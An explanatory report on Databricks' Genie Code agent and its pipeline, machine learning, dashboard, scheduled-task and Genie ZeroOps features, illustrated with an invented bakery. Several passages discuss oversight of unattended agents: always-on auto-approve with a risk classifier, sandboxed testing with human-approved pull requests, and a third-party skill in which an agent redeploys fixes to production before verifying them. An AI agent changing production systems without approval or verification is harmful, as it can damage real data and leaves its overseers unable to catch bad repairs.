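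Partner models are on by default, and administrators can no longer turn them off on the settings page. For now, administrators can still turn them off through an API, but eventually they will have to ask their Databricks account team. Workspaces where the models are already off will keep that setting.

### Instructions, skills and outside tools

Users can make up for some of what the agent doesn't know by telling it how their team works. The instruction files from the previous section are the simplest way, but they apply to almost every task. In *Personalizing Genie Code with instructions, skills, memory, and MCP*, Banchik, Oshri and colleagues point out that a rule about formatting SQL also applies when the user is debugging Python. They recommend instructions for preferences that always hold and skills for particular tasks.

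A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a description of when to use the skill, followed by the instructions, according to Databricks' *Extend Genie Code with agent skills*. Databricks recommends including clear steps, examples and unusual cases. The folder can also contain templates, other documents and scripts for the agent to run.

At the bakery, the finance team could write a skill for calculating monthly revenue. It might include instructions to subtract refunds, leave out staff purchases and then run a script that compares the total with the month's bank deposits. The script would provide part of the test that data questions normally lack. If revenue and deposits differed by more than a few pounds, the agent would have reason to recheck the calculation.

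Genie Code decides which skills to load by comparing the request with each skill's description. This saves space in the model's input, but the agent may overlook a skill with a vague description. The user can make sure a skill loads by typing @ and its name. Databricks advises writing a separate skill for each task, which helps the agent recognize when one applies.

Skills can belong to one user or to a whole workspace. Genie Code comes with built-in skills for common work such as dashboards and pipelines, and it can also write new ones. Banchik and colleagues suggest that users ask the agent to save the method as a skill after finishing a piece of work with it. Any mistake in that session could then end up in the skill and recur every time someone uses it. Databricks recommends testing new skills on typical tasks and keeping them under version control so a team can return to an earlier version.

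Databricks' *Vital Skills* (October 27, 2026) presents a larger example, a library of healthcare and life sciences skills that Databricks' industry experts built for analytical and scientific work with Genie Code. Skills are well suited to medicine because so much depends on definitions that are not in the data. For instance, a hospital that counts how many patients return within 30 days has to decide whether to include planned operations and transfers from other hospitals. A skill can record those decisions once, so analysts don't have to explain them to the agent each time.

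Large organizations may end up with many copies of the same skill. A beta feature, described in Databricks' *Skills support in Unity Gateway*, lets them store skills in Unity Catalog and share them under the same kinds of permissions as tables.

#### Connections to other software

When a task needs facts held in another program, Genie Code can reach them through MCP. Databricks' *Connect Genie Code to MCP servers* lists ready-made connections to Google Drive, Gmail, Microsoft 365, Slack, GitHub and the project software Jira, among others. Users can also connect the agent to their company's own tools or to a Genie Agent, which answers questions about its subject area. Workspace administrators decide which MCP servers are available.

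The actions the agent can take vary by connection. In Gmail and Outlook, it can draft emails but not send them. In Slack, it can send messages but not edit or delete them afterward. In GitHub, it can read only public repositories until an administrator or the repository's owner completes further setup.

File formats can be a bigger obstacle, because the connections to Google Drive and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, don't support PDFs. If the caterer's contract were a PDF in SharePoint, Genie Code could not read it through the connection and might miss the 20% discount. The user could attach the PDF to the chat, but she would first have to realize that it mattered.

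Databricks notes that Genie Code doesn't always search connected outside documents automatically, and advises users to name the source in their request, for example by writing "use SharePoint". Genie Code can also search the public web for current information from outside the company, such as recent release notes, and cite what it finds.

### Parallel chats and effort levels

A user can run several Genie Code chats at once, each on its own task, and they continue in the background when she switches between them. Powell and colleagues quote Moritz Schiek, a consultant at Bosch, who runs more than 15 chats a day for different notebooks and other assets. He described managing them across tabs as one of the biggest sources of friction in his work. The full-page version of Genie Code, which Databricks introduced in June 2026, lists the chats in one place and shows which are running and which are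 waiting for an answer. For tasks with several steps in a notebook or the SQL editor, the user must still keep the tab open.

With parallel chats, unlike parallel thinking, the user has to compare and combine the results herself. She could still ask Genie Code an important question in two separate chats. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Matching answers aren't necessarily right, because both chats may have used the same wrong table.

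The user can also set Genie Code's effort for each chat to one of two levels. Auto, the default, is meant to give the highest quality on any task, while Low costs less and is intended for simpler ones. It can be hard to know in advance which tasks are simple. For example, the manager's question about the two cake dashboards was one sentence long, but answering it took a search across several systems, a correction and a contract.

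## Building pipelines, machine learning models and dashboards

Genie Code's output depends on where the user opens it. In the pipeline editor, it writes code files that may later run every night. In a notebook, it can train a machine learning model. On a dashboard, it creates charts and the queries behind them. In each case, the user describes what she wants, approves the agent's steps and reviews the result.

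### Pipelines

An engineer can request a pipeline in a sentence or two. In a sample prompt from Databricks' *Use Genie Code for pipeline development*, the user asks the agent to read a table of raw sales, clean the data and add "useful quality expectations", meaning rules that the data should satisfy. In *Agentic data engineering with Genie Code and Lakeflow*, Oshri, Steenstra and colleagues describe how Genie Code can build a pipeline in three layers named bronze, silver and gold. At the bakery, bronze would hold the receipts as the tills sent them, silver would hold the receipts without duplicates, and gold would hold each shop's daily totals. If the engineer later finds a mistake in the cleaning code, she can rebuild silver and gold from the raw receipts.

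Genie Code marks its changes in each file, and the engineer can check them one by one or all together at the end. According to Databricks, the actions that need her approval include a dry run, which checks the pipeline's code without updating any tables, and a full refresh, which empties the tables and rebuilds them from the source. The full refresh is much riskier. If the tills keep receipts for only a year, a full refresh of the bronze table would erase all older sales.

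In the same chat, the engineer can ask for a job that runs the pipeline at 3 a.m. and retries it after a failure. Oshri and colleagues write that tasks that used to take weeks now take hours, but they give no measurements. In *Getting More Out of Databricks Genie Code*, the data engineer Matthew Norberg writes that he had used the product for a couple of years, and that after the name change it began to feel like "a real development partner". His impression is useful evidence of what working with the agent is like, but less useful for judging how often its pipelines are correct.

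#### Change data capture and quality rules

The bakery also needs an up-to-date list of its wholesale customers, which the sales team keeps in another database. With change data capture, that database sends only the changes, so the bakery doesn't have to copy the whole list every night. According to Databricks' *Change data capture and snapshots*, each change contains the new values, the type of operation (insert, update or delete) and a number or timestamp that marks its place in the sequence.

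Here is an illustration with invented data. The customer table lists Café Ana at Mill Lane with a standing order worth £80, and Café Ben at Dock Street with one worth £60. Three changes arrive in this order:

| Arrival | Sequence number | Customer | New address | New order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | Café Ana | High Street | £80 |
| Second | 11 | Café Ana | Station Road | £80 |
| Third | 13 | Café Ben | Park Row | −£50 |

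Café Ana moved to Station Road (change 11) and then to High Street (change 12), but change 11 reached the pipeline late. A script that applies changes as they arrive would leave Station Road as the current address, and the bakery would deliver bread to the wrong place. AutoCDC, the Databricks function for applying such changes, compares their sequence numbers. It has already applied change 12, so it ignores change 11. Databricks' *The AUTO CDC APIs* gives a similar example, in which the pipeline ignores update 5 because it arrives after update 6.

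If the bakery wants to keep old addresses, AutoCDC can store a history. It then inserts the late change in order, so Café Ana has three rows: Mill Lane until change 11, Station Road from change 11 to change 12, and High Street since change 12.

The third change has a negative order value. Suppose the pipeline checks each incoming change against the rule `order_value >= 0` before AutoCDC applies it. Databricks' *Manage data quality with pipeline expectations* describes three actions the pipeline can take when a record breaks a rule. By default, it counts the violation but still writes the record, so the table would show −£50. It can also drop the record, or stop the update until someone deals with the problem. To reject the negative value and keep the pipeline running, the engineer has to choose to drop the record. She should therefore check both the rule and the action that Genie Code has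 written.

With that setting, the final table lists Café Ana at High Street (£80) and Café Ben at Dock Street (£60). The pipeline dropped the whole record containing the negative value, so Café Ben's new address was lost too. To avoid such losses, Databricks suggests quarantining invalid records so that someone can examine them.

Deletions can also cause trouble because, in Databricks' sample data, they arrive with their other fields empty. A quality rule must give true or false for every record, but in SQL, comparing an empty value with zero gives neither. The bakery's rule would need an exception for deletions, or a customer who has left might stay in the table.

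These rules check one record at a time and cannot use data from other tables. They would not detect that half of yesterday's receipts are missing, since each receipt that arrived may be valid. For problems like this, Databricks' *Expectation recommendations and advanced patterns* describes a separate validation table that can check row counts or duplicate keys across the data.

Some databases don't provide a list of changes, only a full copy of the table from time to time, so the pipeline has to compare each copy with the previous one. If Café Ana moved to Station Road and then moved again between two nightly copies, Station Road would never appear in the history. Databricks does not support quality rules on this kind of comparison, so the engineer has to put the checks elsewhere in the pipeline.

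#### Passing the test and failing in production

Databricks' *Clean, Correct Change Data Capture with Spark Declarative Pipelines* warns that code which works in development often breaks when changes arrive late or twice, a source adds a column, or a failed job starts again halfway through. These things happen in production, but test data usually arrives once, complete and in the right order.

Language models can write the code faster, but Jones, Durand and colleagues argue in *Stop hand-coding change data capture pipelines* that this doesn't make it easier to get right. Their post unintentionally gives an example when it compares two versions of a program that records which cities people have lived in, one hand-written and one using AutoCDC. From eight sample changes, AutoCDC produces seven rows of history. The hand-written script would produce three, because it first discards all but each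 person's latest change. A second run on the same data would add those three rows again. A test that ran the script once and checked only each person's current city would still pass.

Jones and colleagues note that mistakes in history tables may appear only weeks later, as slowly drifting figures. They say a typical AutoCDC definition takes about 6 to 10 lines, compared with 40 to more than 200 for hand-written code. When an agent writes the pipeline, a shorter definition gives it less to get wrong and leaves the engineer less to read.

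They also say that Genie Code can use AutoCDC to generate pipelines that are "correct by design". That claim is too strong, because someone still has to tell AutoCDC which column identifies a customer and which one gives the order of changes. If Genie Code ordered the changes by arrival time, Café Ana's bread would still go to Station Road.

The engineer can test for this without knowing the right answer. She can feed in the three changes in all six orders, and then feed them in twice. The current customer table should come out the same every time.

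Staging and production also usually have separate tables, permissions and schedules, and staging often holds much less data. A script that contains the name of a staging table can pass every test and then fill the managers' real dashboard with old test receipts. A query that recalculates every sale since the bakery opened may take seconds in staging and hours in production. Genie Code can investigate why a table needs a full recalculation and suggest a query that processes only the new sales, although some queries can't work that way.

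Databricks promised at launch that Genie Code would allow for these differences. One way it can do so is with Declarative Automation Bundles, project files that hold separate settings for each environment. According to Oshri and colleagues, the agent can update and validate these files and deploy the project from them. The engineer still has to make the staging data realistic, with late and duplicate changes.

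### A machine learning model from start to finish

Powell and colleagues write that in a machine learning project, "the model is the small part". Databricks' *Build end-to-end ML workflows with Genie Code* (December 3, 2026) likewise says that a team must also manage features, deployment, automation and monitoring. Suppose the bakery wants to predict which of its 1,000 wholesale customers will cancel in the next month, so the sales team can call them first.

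Genie Code starts with features, the pieces of information the model uses to make its prediction. For each café, it might calculate the number of orders in the last 30 days, the trend in their value and the number of late deliveries. It can search Unity Catalog for features that the team already uses. The user has to define the outcome, for example by deciding whether a café that pauses its order over the summer counts as having cancelled.

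A feature can accidentally reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. If a bakery sends a final invoice after a customer cancels, a model that can see this invoice will predict cancellations very well on past data but be useless in practice, because the invoice doesn't exist yet when the sales team needs the prediction. *What's New in the AI Platform* (Sundaresan and Del Balso, 2026) lists this kind of leak among the problems that Genie Code has the context to judge. It does not report how often Genie Code catches one, so the user should check that every feature was available on the date of the prediction.

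#### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cafés cancel in a typical month. Data scientists call this class imbalance, because one outcome is much rarer than the other. A model that predicts that every café will stay is right 95% of the time and helps nobody. A second model, which flags 80 cafés and finds 40 of the 50 cancellations, has exactly the same accuracy:

| | Predicts that everyone stays | Flags 80 cafés |
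|---|---|---|
| Cancellations found | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 40 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The sales team would much prefer the second model, since a needless phone call costs less than a lost customer. In a sample prompt from Microsoft's documentation, the user therefore asks Genie Code to judge a cancellation model by AUC as well as accuracy. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen café that cancels than to a randomly chosen café that stays. The first model gives every café the same score, so its AUC is 50%, no better than random guessing.

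Powell and colleagues say that Genie Code corrects for class imbalance as an experienced practitioner would. A common correction is to give rare cases more weight in training. If each cancellation counted 19 times, the 50 cancellations would have as much total weight as the 950 cafés that stayed. The model's risk scores would then be far too high to read as probabilities. A café with a score of 50% might have only a 5% chance of cancelling. The scores could still rank the cafés well, which is enough for deciding whom to call first but not for forecasting next month's revenue.

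#### Training, comparison and deployment

Genie Code then trains several candidate models. It chooses the computing resources and moves to graphics processors (GPUs) for larger jobs, though an ordinary processor can be enough for 1,000 cafés. The bakery might train the candidates on data from January to June and compare them on July and August. Genie Code can run the team's own evaluation scripts for this comparison, so the team can include the cost of a call and the value of a lost customer.

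Genie Code makes it easy to try many versions of a model, but if it tries 40 and keeps the one with the best score for July and August, part of that score is luck. The team should keep the September data out of training and selection, then test only the winning version on it.

Genie Code logs each run in MLflow. According to Databricks' *Machine learning lifecycle*, the record can include the model's settings and scores, along with the dataset, code and software environment used to produce the model. If someone asks in December why the model rated Café Ana a high risk, the team can find the exact version of the model and run it again. Genie Code can also read these records, for instance when a user asks what else to measure.

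The agent then registers the winning model in Unity Catalog and deploys it to a serving endpoint, where the bakery's sales software can send a café's details and receive a risk score. The features must be defined the same way as in training. If the model learned from orders in the last 30 days and the sales software sends orders since the first of the month, every café will look inactive early in the month. Databricks' Feature Store avoids this by using one definition for both training and serving. A scheduled job can update the predictions, and the team then has to monitor their accuracy.

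#### The Danfoss account

The best-known customer account of this process comes from Danfoss, a Danish engineering company. Radu Dragusin, a principal engineer at Danfoss, said in a statement that Databricks published that his team used Genie Code to go "from raw data to a governed, production-ready ML workflow in 90 minutes". He said that in that time they created tables, explored the data, trained and compared models, registered them and deployed the best one, with time left to optimize for the business outcome that mattered most.

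The account makes it plausible that Genie Code can complete all the stages quickly. But Databricks selected the account, and it omits the size of the dataset, the quality of the model and how long the same work would have taken by hand. The remark about time left over suggests a fixed-length session, which may have been simpler than a normal project. "Production-ready" also doesn't mean the model had handled real requests.

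Databricks' *Building End-to-End ML Systems With Genie Code*, a summary of a conference session, says that models and notebooks written by agents accumulate faster than people can review them. The speakers' answer was to have AI judges check for regressions, after adjusting the judges to match human ratings. They warned that badly adjusted judges miss regressions, so people still have to check the judges.

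### Dashboards and shared definitions

To create a dashboard, the user might name a table and ask for sales trends by shop. Genie Code finds the data, writes the queries, draws the charts and arranges them on pages with filters, according to Databricks' *Use Genie Code for dashboard authoring*. It can also restyle an existing dashboard when asked to "beautify" the page. As in notebooks, the user has to keep the tab open while the agent works, and can then refine the dashboard in the same chat and publish it.

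A dashboard's layout is easy to review because the user can see it. The calculations need more care because departments may define the same figure differently. In an example from Databricks' *Business Semantics*, the sales department counts closed deals and reports first-quarter revenue of $4.2 million, finance goes by the invoice date and reports $4.0 million, and a dashboard subtracts refunds and shows $3.8 million.

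A metric view, the shared definition described earlier, sets the formula. It lets users choose the grouping, as Databricks' *Unity Catalog metric views* explains, so one definition of revenue per customer can produce figures by shop, by month or for the whole company.

This matters because many figures can't be added up. Suppose the bakery's Leeds and York shops each have 10 wholesale customers, four customers buy from both, and total revenue is £1,600. The chain has 16 customers, who spend £100 each on average. A dashboard that adds the two shops' customer counts would show 20 customers and an average of £80. A metric view recalculates from the individual sales for each grouping and counts every customer once.

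Genie Code looks for metric views first and uses ordinary tables if it finds none, according to Databricks' *Tutorial*. For complex calculations, it typically writes a new query just for the dashboard. The formula in that query may differ from the one the user's colleagues use, so it is worth checking.

The tutorial's example shows another reason to look closely, because a price change can move the amount sold and the value of sales in opposite directions. The user asks Genie Code for a dashboard that predicts how avocado sales would change at a different price. The agent estimates the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the amount sold for each 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price rise would reduce the amount sold by 5% but raise the value of sales by 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045).

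But the estimate comes from past sales. If shops discount avocados just before the Super Bowl, when people buy more of them anyway, the calculation counts all the extra sales as an effect of the discount. The tutorial suggests adding R² to the dashboard as a measure of accuracy, but R² measures how well the model fits the past data and can be high even when the predicted effect of a price change is wrong. A polished dashboard with sliders makes such an estimate look more certain than it is.

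### Finding and fixing faults

Quick Fix is for basic single-line errors, such as a misspelled column name. Users can accept a suggestion and run the code with one click. When Databricks introduced Quick Fix in the earlier Assistant, it reported that users accepted its suggestions about 12% to 20% more often than those from Diagnose Error, depending on the type of error. But users can accept a suggestion that is wrong. If the column "price" has disappeared, Quick Fix might suggest "list_price" when the right replacement is "gross_price". The code would then run without that error but calculate the wrong revenue.

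Diagnose Error handles more complex problems. It proposes changes next to the original code, and accepting them does not run the code, according to Databricks' *Get coding help from Genie Code*. The user can therefore read the changes before running the code.

A notebook can fail because of its environment, the set of software packages installed for it, even when its code is fine. For example, someone may have installed a new version of a package. Editing the code could hide the symptom and leave the next notebook to fail in the same way. Genie Code has a separate command, `/repairEnvironment`, for failed installations, and can also inspect the environment to decide whether a package or the code caused the failure.

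When eight GPUs train a model together and one runs out of memory, the other seven may report only that the connection to it was lost, so the first error message is not always the most useful one. Databricks' *Use Genie Code with AI Runtime* says that the agent can help separate the original failure from the errors that follow. It also warns that Genie Code can make mistakes and that some diagnoses need extra logs.

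Faults in upstream data are harder to detect because they may not cause an error. If the tills in York go offline for an afternoon, the bakery's pipeline runs normally and reports low sales. According to Databricks, Genie Code can trace data from table to table and point out unexpected changes in columns or row counts, so it could flag that the York shop sent half the usual number of receipts. Someone may have to phone the shop to find out whether the tills failed or it closed early.

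### Moving old code and reading documents

Companies that switch to Databricks often bring years of code. Genie Migrate converts SQL written for other systems, such as Oracle and Snowflake. A beta feature of Genie Code can also convert whole projects from dbt and Informatica, two products for transforming data. The user uploads the project, creates an empty pipeline and gives the agent the project's location. Genie Code reads the project, asks the user for any missing choices and writes a description of the project's logic that doesn't depend on the old tool. It uses this description to generate the new pipeline, which it then checks and repairs.

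Databricks says that the agent repeats the repairs "until the pipeline is correct", but also tells users to compare the results with the original before relying on them. Comparing is safer, because a converted query can run without errors and still return different numbers. For example, dividing the whole number 5 by 2 gives 2 in T-SQL, Microsoft's version of SQL, but 2.5 in Databricks. Migration has an advantage over most data work because the old system provides the expected answers.

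Databricks says Genie Code can also build pipelines that sort documents and extract data from them. The bakery could use one to turn suppliers' invoices into a table with columns for the supplier, date, items and total. The agent can help evaluate the results too. One simple check is whether the item prices plus tax equal the total on each invoice.

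## Running unattended and maintaining production systems

The bakery's pipeline runs at 3 a.m., when nobody is awake to approve an agent's next step. An agent that maintains production systems has to find and investigate faults on its own. In its March press release, Databricks wrote that Genie Code "monitors Lakeflow pipelines and AI models in the background". The company also said that Genie Code fixed hallucinations in other AI agents by analyzing records of their steps.

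In its report on the launch, however, heise online cited Databricks itself as saying that the background agents were not yet available and would follow soon. The company released the pieces over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 11 | Databricks launches Genie Code and claims background monitoring |
| June | Databricks announces scheduled tasks as "coming soon" and Genie ZeroOps for a private preview "in the coming weeks" |
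| July 23 | Scheduled tasks enter beta |
| August 27 | Genie Code becomes available as a task inside a job, in beta |
| September 1 | Scheduled tasks become generally available |
| Mid-November | Databricks' documentation includes a setup guide for Genie ZeroOps |

The dates for July, August and September come from Databricks' release notes *July 2026* (2026), *August 2026* (2026) and *September 2026* (2026). Genie Code therefore could not run fully unattended until more than four months after its launch.

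As of December 2026, scheduled tasks are a finished feature. The job task may be one too, because its documentation page had no beta label in late November. The documentation index doesn't give a release stage for ZeroOps, but Databricks had published an overview and a setup guide by mid-November, which suggests that the product is past a small private trial.

ZeroOps comes closest to what Databricks claimed in March. It is a separate product that customers have to set up, although it uses Genie Code to investigate and repair faults. It proposes changes and waits for a person to approve them, so it does less on its own than Databricks promised in the press release. The March claim covered AI models, but the short description in the documentation index lists only jobs, pipelines and tables. Aslam and colleagues had said in June that machine learning would be included from the start of the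 preview.

Databricks launched another background agent, the "always-on" Genie, on November 11. It is easy to confuse with ZeroOps because both have an inbox. Databricks (2026) presented it as an assistant for a company's staff in general that manages long-running work and brings decisions to people through the inbox and email. It does not replace Genie Code or ZeroOps.

### Scheduled tasks

A scheduled task is a prompt that Genie Code runs at set times. An engineer can create one in chat, for example by asking Genie Code to summarize her overnight jobs every morning at six. According to Databricks' *Genie Code scheduled tasks*, she can also pick a suggested task or fill in a form with a title, prompt, schedule and time zone.

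Each run is a full Genie Code session with the permissions of the person who created the task. Nobody is present to approve the agent's actions, so auto-approve is always on, and an AI classifier blocks actions it rates as risky. The results appear in a new chat, where the engineer can read what the agent did and ask follow-up questions. A run doesn't continue the previous day's chat, but she can include a comparison with the day before in every summary by naming a table that holds the earlier figures.

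She can share the chat from a single run but not the task itself. If she goes on holiday, her colleagues won't see the morning summaries unless she shares them or has instructed Genie Code in the prompt to post them somewhere. Runs also count toward her usage limit. Once she reaches it, Genie Code still attempts each run, but the run fails, so the lack of a warning in the morning doesn't prove that nothing went wrong overnight.

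A fixed schedule is also a poor way to start a task that depends on other work. If the bakery's pipeline normally finishes at five, a summary scheduled for six usually works. But if the pipeline takes four hours one night and is still running at six, Genie Code would summarize an unfinished run. A task inside a job avoids this because it can start after the tasks it depends on have finished.

### A Genie Code task inside a job

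A Lakeflow job is a chain of tasks, such as collecting receipts, cleaning them and refreshing a dashboard. An engineer can add Genie Code to the chain by choosing it as the task type and writing a prompt. In one example from Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs*, the agent checks the latest results in the `batch_errors` table. If `error_count` is above 5, it summarizes the errors by type and severity and posts the summary to a Slack channel.

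The prompt looks precise, but suppose the bakery's table contains these invented results from last night:

| Shop | Type | Severity | error_count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Missing price | High | 4 |
| Leeds | Duplicate receipt | Low | 3 |
| York | Missing price | High | 2 |

No row is above 5, so an agent that checks each row would post nothing, while one that adds up the rows would find nine errors and post a warning. Genie Code could ask the engineer which she meant in an ordinary chat, but in a job it has to choose, and it may choose differently on another night. The engineer can prevent this by asking for the sum of `error_count` across all rows from the latest run. She should also ask for a warning if the table has no rows from last night, since an old table would otherwise look like a night with few errors.

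The agent can post to Slack because the task inherits the Genie Code settings and MCP connections of the user who configured it. Nobody reviews the message before the agent posts it, so a false alarm goes straight to the channel.

Lakeflow also has a task that evaluates a SQL alert, and later tasks can branch on the result. The bakery could use this alert to check the threshold of 5 without a language model, then call Genie Code only when there are errors to explain. The check would give the same result every time for the same data, and the company wouldn't pay for an agent on other nights.

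#### Parameters and earlier results

An engineer can reuse one prompt for several regions by putting a parameter's name in double curly braces. Databricks replaces the name with the current value when the task runs. The prompt can also include the job's ID, its start date or a value from an earlier task. In one documented example, an earlier task called `ingest` supplies the name of a sales table, a job parameter supplies the region, and Genie Code summarizes yesterday's sales for that region.

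The two kinds of reference fail differently. If `ingest` doesn't supply the table's name, the Genie Code task fails before it starts, so the engineer can see that something went wrong. If she misspells the parameter `region` as `regoin`, Databricks leaves the placeholder in the prompt. The agent then has to work out what "regoin" means, and might summarize every region or the wrong one. The misspelling is more dangerous because the job can still finish normally.

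Genie Code can also read the outputs of earlier tasks during the run, if the prompt describes which ones to use. This is convenient for long results such as error reports. Inserting the value directly into the prompt is safer for a table name or a date, because the agent doesn't have to find it.

#### Passing the answer on

When the task ends, the job's page shows the prompt, the agent's final message and a link to the full chat. If the run succeeds, later tasks can use the final message as a parameter, in an if/else condition or in a Genie Code prompt.

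Free text works badly as a condition. If a job runs an emergency step only when the message equals "ALERT", the message "ALERT: nine errors found" would make it skip that step. The prompt should ask for only the single word. Chaining two agents adds another risk, because the second may build on the first one's mistakes. If each does its part correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other, both parts are right only 81% of the time.

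#### Stated limits

Databricks lists two limitations. Users can't turn off auto-approve, and they can't review actions before the agent carries them out. They also have to create the task by hand in the Jobs interface, because Databricks doesn't support creating it through its API, its software development kits or Declarative Automation Bundles. A team that uses bundles to move jobs from staging to production has to add the Genie Code task separately in each environment, and the two prompts can easily end up different.

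Retries, which an engineer can configure for the task, also need some care. Repeating a read-only query is harmless, but if the task fails after the agent posts its summary, a retry may post the summary again.

### Genie ZeroOps

Genie ZeroOps monitors jobs, pipelines and tables without needing a prompt for each check. The customer chooses which ones it monitors and what it may do. Problems appear in an inbox in order of severity, each with a probable cause and a proposed fix. Aslam and colleagues divide the process into four steps: detect, assess, remediate and verify.

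#### Detecting an error that causes no crash

When a pipeline crashes, the platform records the failed step, the time and the error message. The crash may also stop the pipeline before it writes bad data. After a silent error, the platform records the run as a success, and the only evidence of the error is in the data. To detect the error, a monitor needs an estimate of what normal data looks like.

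Suppose the bakery has 20 shops that each send about 1,000 receipts a day. The daily total is about 20,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies) of 1,000. If one shop's receipts go missing, the total drops to about 19,000. Under a normal distribution, the total is that low or lower on about 16% of days, so the drop wouldn't justify an alarm. But the count for that one shop drops from 1,000 to zero.

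Checking every shop separately would catch the error, but more checks produce more false alarms. A company that runs 2,000 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect 20 false alarms a day. Engineers who receive that many will soon ignore them.

ZeroOps draws on metrics, logs and run histories, and Databricks says it builds on the company's existing tool for monitoring data quality. A related feature gives each job a health score and lets the user start Genie Code from it. That feature includes data quality only if the customer has enabled monitoring for the groups of tables that the job writes to. If ZeroOps has the same requirement, it could miss silent errors in unmonitored tables.

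#### Tracing the fault

Lineage helps trace a fault back toward its cause and forward to whatever else it has damaged. In a demonstration described on Databricks' *Genie ZeroOps* page, the agents did both to investigate a silent drop in data.

Suppose the bakery's reported daily sales fall by 12% overnight. The totals table is built from a table of cleaned receipts, which is built from the raw receipts and a product list. The raw receipts look normal, but the cleaned table is 12% short. The product list lost all its rye breads yesterday, and the pipeline drops any receipt whose product is not on the list. The fault is therefore two steps upstream of the totals, in a table that someone reading the pipeline's code would have no reason to suspect.

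The agent follows the lineage forward from the product list and finds that the list also feeds the forecast for ordering flour. Nobody has complained about the forecast yet, but without a correction, the bakery will buy too little rye flour.

Lineage shows where a fault could have come from, but not necessarily what caused it. If two upstream tables changed on the same night, the agent has to compare their contents or rerun the pipeline with an older version of each. Lineage may also end where the data entered the platform, so it would miss a cause such as a supplier removing the products from its own system.

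#### Writing and testing the fix

ZeroOps then generates code for a fix, using the team's GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) and Jira tickets as context. The tickets can matter more than the code because the right fix depends on why the data changed. If someone deleted the rye bread entries by accident, the bakery should restore them. But if a ticket shows that the bakery gave its rye breads new product codes, restoring the old entries would be wrong, and the pipeline needs a way to match old codes with new ones.

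ZeroOps tests the fix on a shallow clone of the table, so it can use real data without changing the original. A large table consists of many data files and a list of the files that currently belong to it. A shallow clone copies only the list, so both tables read the same files. When a test changes the clone, Databricks writes new files for the clone and leaves the old ones unchanged.

If the receipts table has 1,000 files of one gigabyte each, a full copy would take another 1,000 gigabytes. In a simple case where the fix rewrites three files, the shallow clone needs only about three gigabytes. The agent can try out a repair on a very large table without waiting for a full copy.

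The clone runs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted permissions and no outside network connection. According to Databricks' *Agentic Data Engineering with Genie Code and Genie ZeroOps*, the sandbox blocks direct writes to production. ZeroOps uses read-only checks and dry runs where it can, and shallow copies when a test has to write data. The fix then goes to the team as a pull request, which a person has to approve before the fix reaches production.

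The clone contains real data, so it allows a better test than most staging environments do, but the test covers only data that existed when ZeroOps made the clone. The test's value also depends on what it measures. A fix that replaces missing prices with zero would stop the errors and restore the usual number of rows but make revenue wrong. Whoever approves the pull request should therefore check which figures the test compared.

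#### Machine learning models

A model can keep answering requests without errors while its predictions get worse. Aslam and colleagues say that when this happens, ZeroOps trains a new candidate on corrected features and tests it by the same criteria as the production model. ZeroOps shows the team the candidate only if it scores measurably better. The team can then send the candidate a growing share of live requests before it replaces the production model.

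The wait for correct answers limits how fast this can work. The bakery has to wait a month to find out whether today's predictions from its customer cancellation model were right. Until then, a monitor can only check for indirect signs of a problem, such as a sudden change in a feature's values.

Aslam and colleagues report no figures on how often ZeroOps finds the right cause or proposes a correct fix. Databricks advertised a conference session with a live demonstration in which an engineer fixes a broken revenue dashboard in two minutes. A prepared demonstration can show how the product is supposed to work, but not how well it handles faults that Databricks didn't choose.

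### Whether a general coding agent could do this

Aslam and colleagues argue that coding agents can't automate this work because they aren't part of the data platform. They say these agents lack the metrics, logs and lineage needed to find a fault, and have no safe way to test a fix on production data.

Customers can grant much of the missing access. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a product that detects bad data and failed jobs in Databricks and shows end-to-end lineage. On August 31, Databricks released a beta table of pipeline events that customers can query, including errors and data quality metrics. An agent with permission to run SQL could read the table. In September, Databricks added a command-line tool that connects Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents to MCP servers the customer has approved.

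A skill on skills.sh, a site that publishes skills for AI agents, gives a coding agent instructions to deploy Databricks jobs and pipelines, monitor them, diagnose failures, apply fixes and verify the results. The agent goes through this loop up to three times before it turns to the user. The skill is evidence that someone has assigned this work to agents, but not that they do it well.

The order of the skill's steps also supports part of Databricks' argument. The agent redeploys its fix before verifying it, whereas ZeroOps tests a fix before it reaches production. If the skill were used directly on a production pipeline, a bad repair could damage real tables before the agent noticed. A customer could avoid this by giving the coding agent shallow clones and an isolated test environment, but would have to correctly set up and maintain the permissions and network rules.

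So "can't" is too strong. ZeroOps's advantage is that Databricks supplies the monitoring, lineage and sandbox together. That could save a small data team a lot of work, but a company that already has its own monitoring and test environments would gain less.

### Acting at once or waiting for approval

If the pipeline breaks at 3 a.m., ZeroOps can find the cause and test a repair during the night, but the dashboard stays wrong until an engineer approves the pull request in the morning. A job task with the prompt "find the fault and fix it" could edit the code and rerun the pipeline before anyone wakes up, if the classifier allows it, but it could also make things worse.

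Whether the agent should act at once or wait depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of a bad repair. If a late dashboard costs the bakery £200 in badly planned deliveries and a wrong repair costs £5,000 to undo, acting at once saves money only if fewer than 4% of repairs are wrong, because 4% of £5,000 is £200. A company can't make this comparison without measurements of how often the agent's repairs are right.

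Databricks suggests cautious uses for job tasks: a summary of overnight results, a list of anomalies, a proposed fix for a Jira ticket and a weekly compliance audit. A person can read each result before anything in production changes. But a job task has no approval step, so the prompt has to keep the task to that role. Databricks says it has kept the approval step in a beta for its Lakebase databases, which applies the ZeroOps idea to slow queries and similar problems, with Genie proposing a fix and the user confirming it.

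The 4% calculation assumes that the engineer catches every wrong repair. If she gets 20 proposed fixes each morning, all of which passed their sandbox tests, she may start approving them without reading them closely.

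## Permissions, approvals and data exposure

Unity Catalog permissions limit which data Genie Code can access and which operations it can perform. Separate approval settings determine which of those permitted actions go ahead.

### The agent can do what its user can do

According to Databricks, Genie Code can access only the data, and perform only the operations, that its user has permission for. If the bakery's analyst can't read the payroll table, Genie Code can't read it for her, even if she clicks "Allow". Genie One and Genie Agents can run only read-only queries, but Genie Code can also change data, because building a pipeline requires writing to tables.

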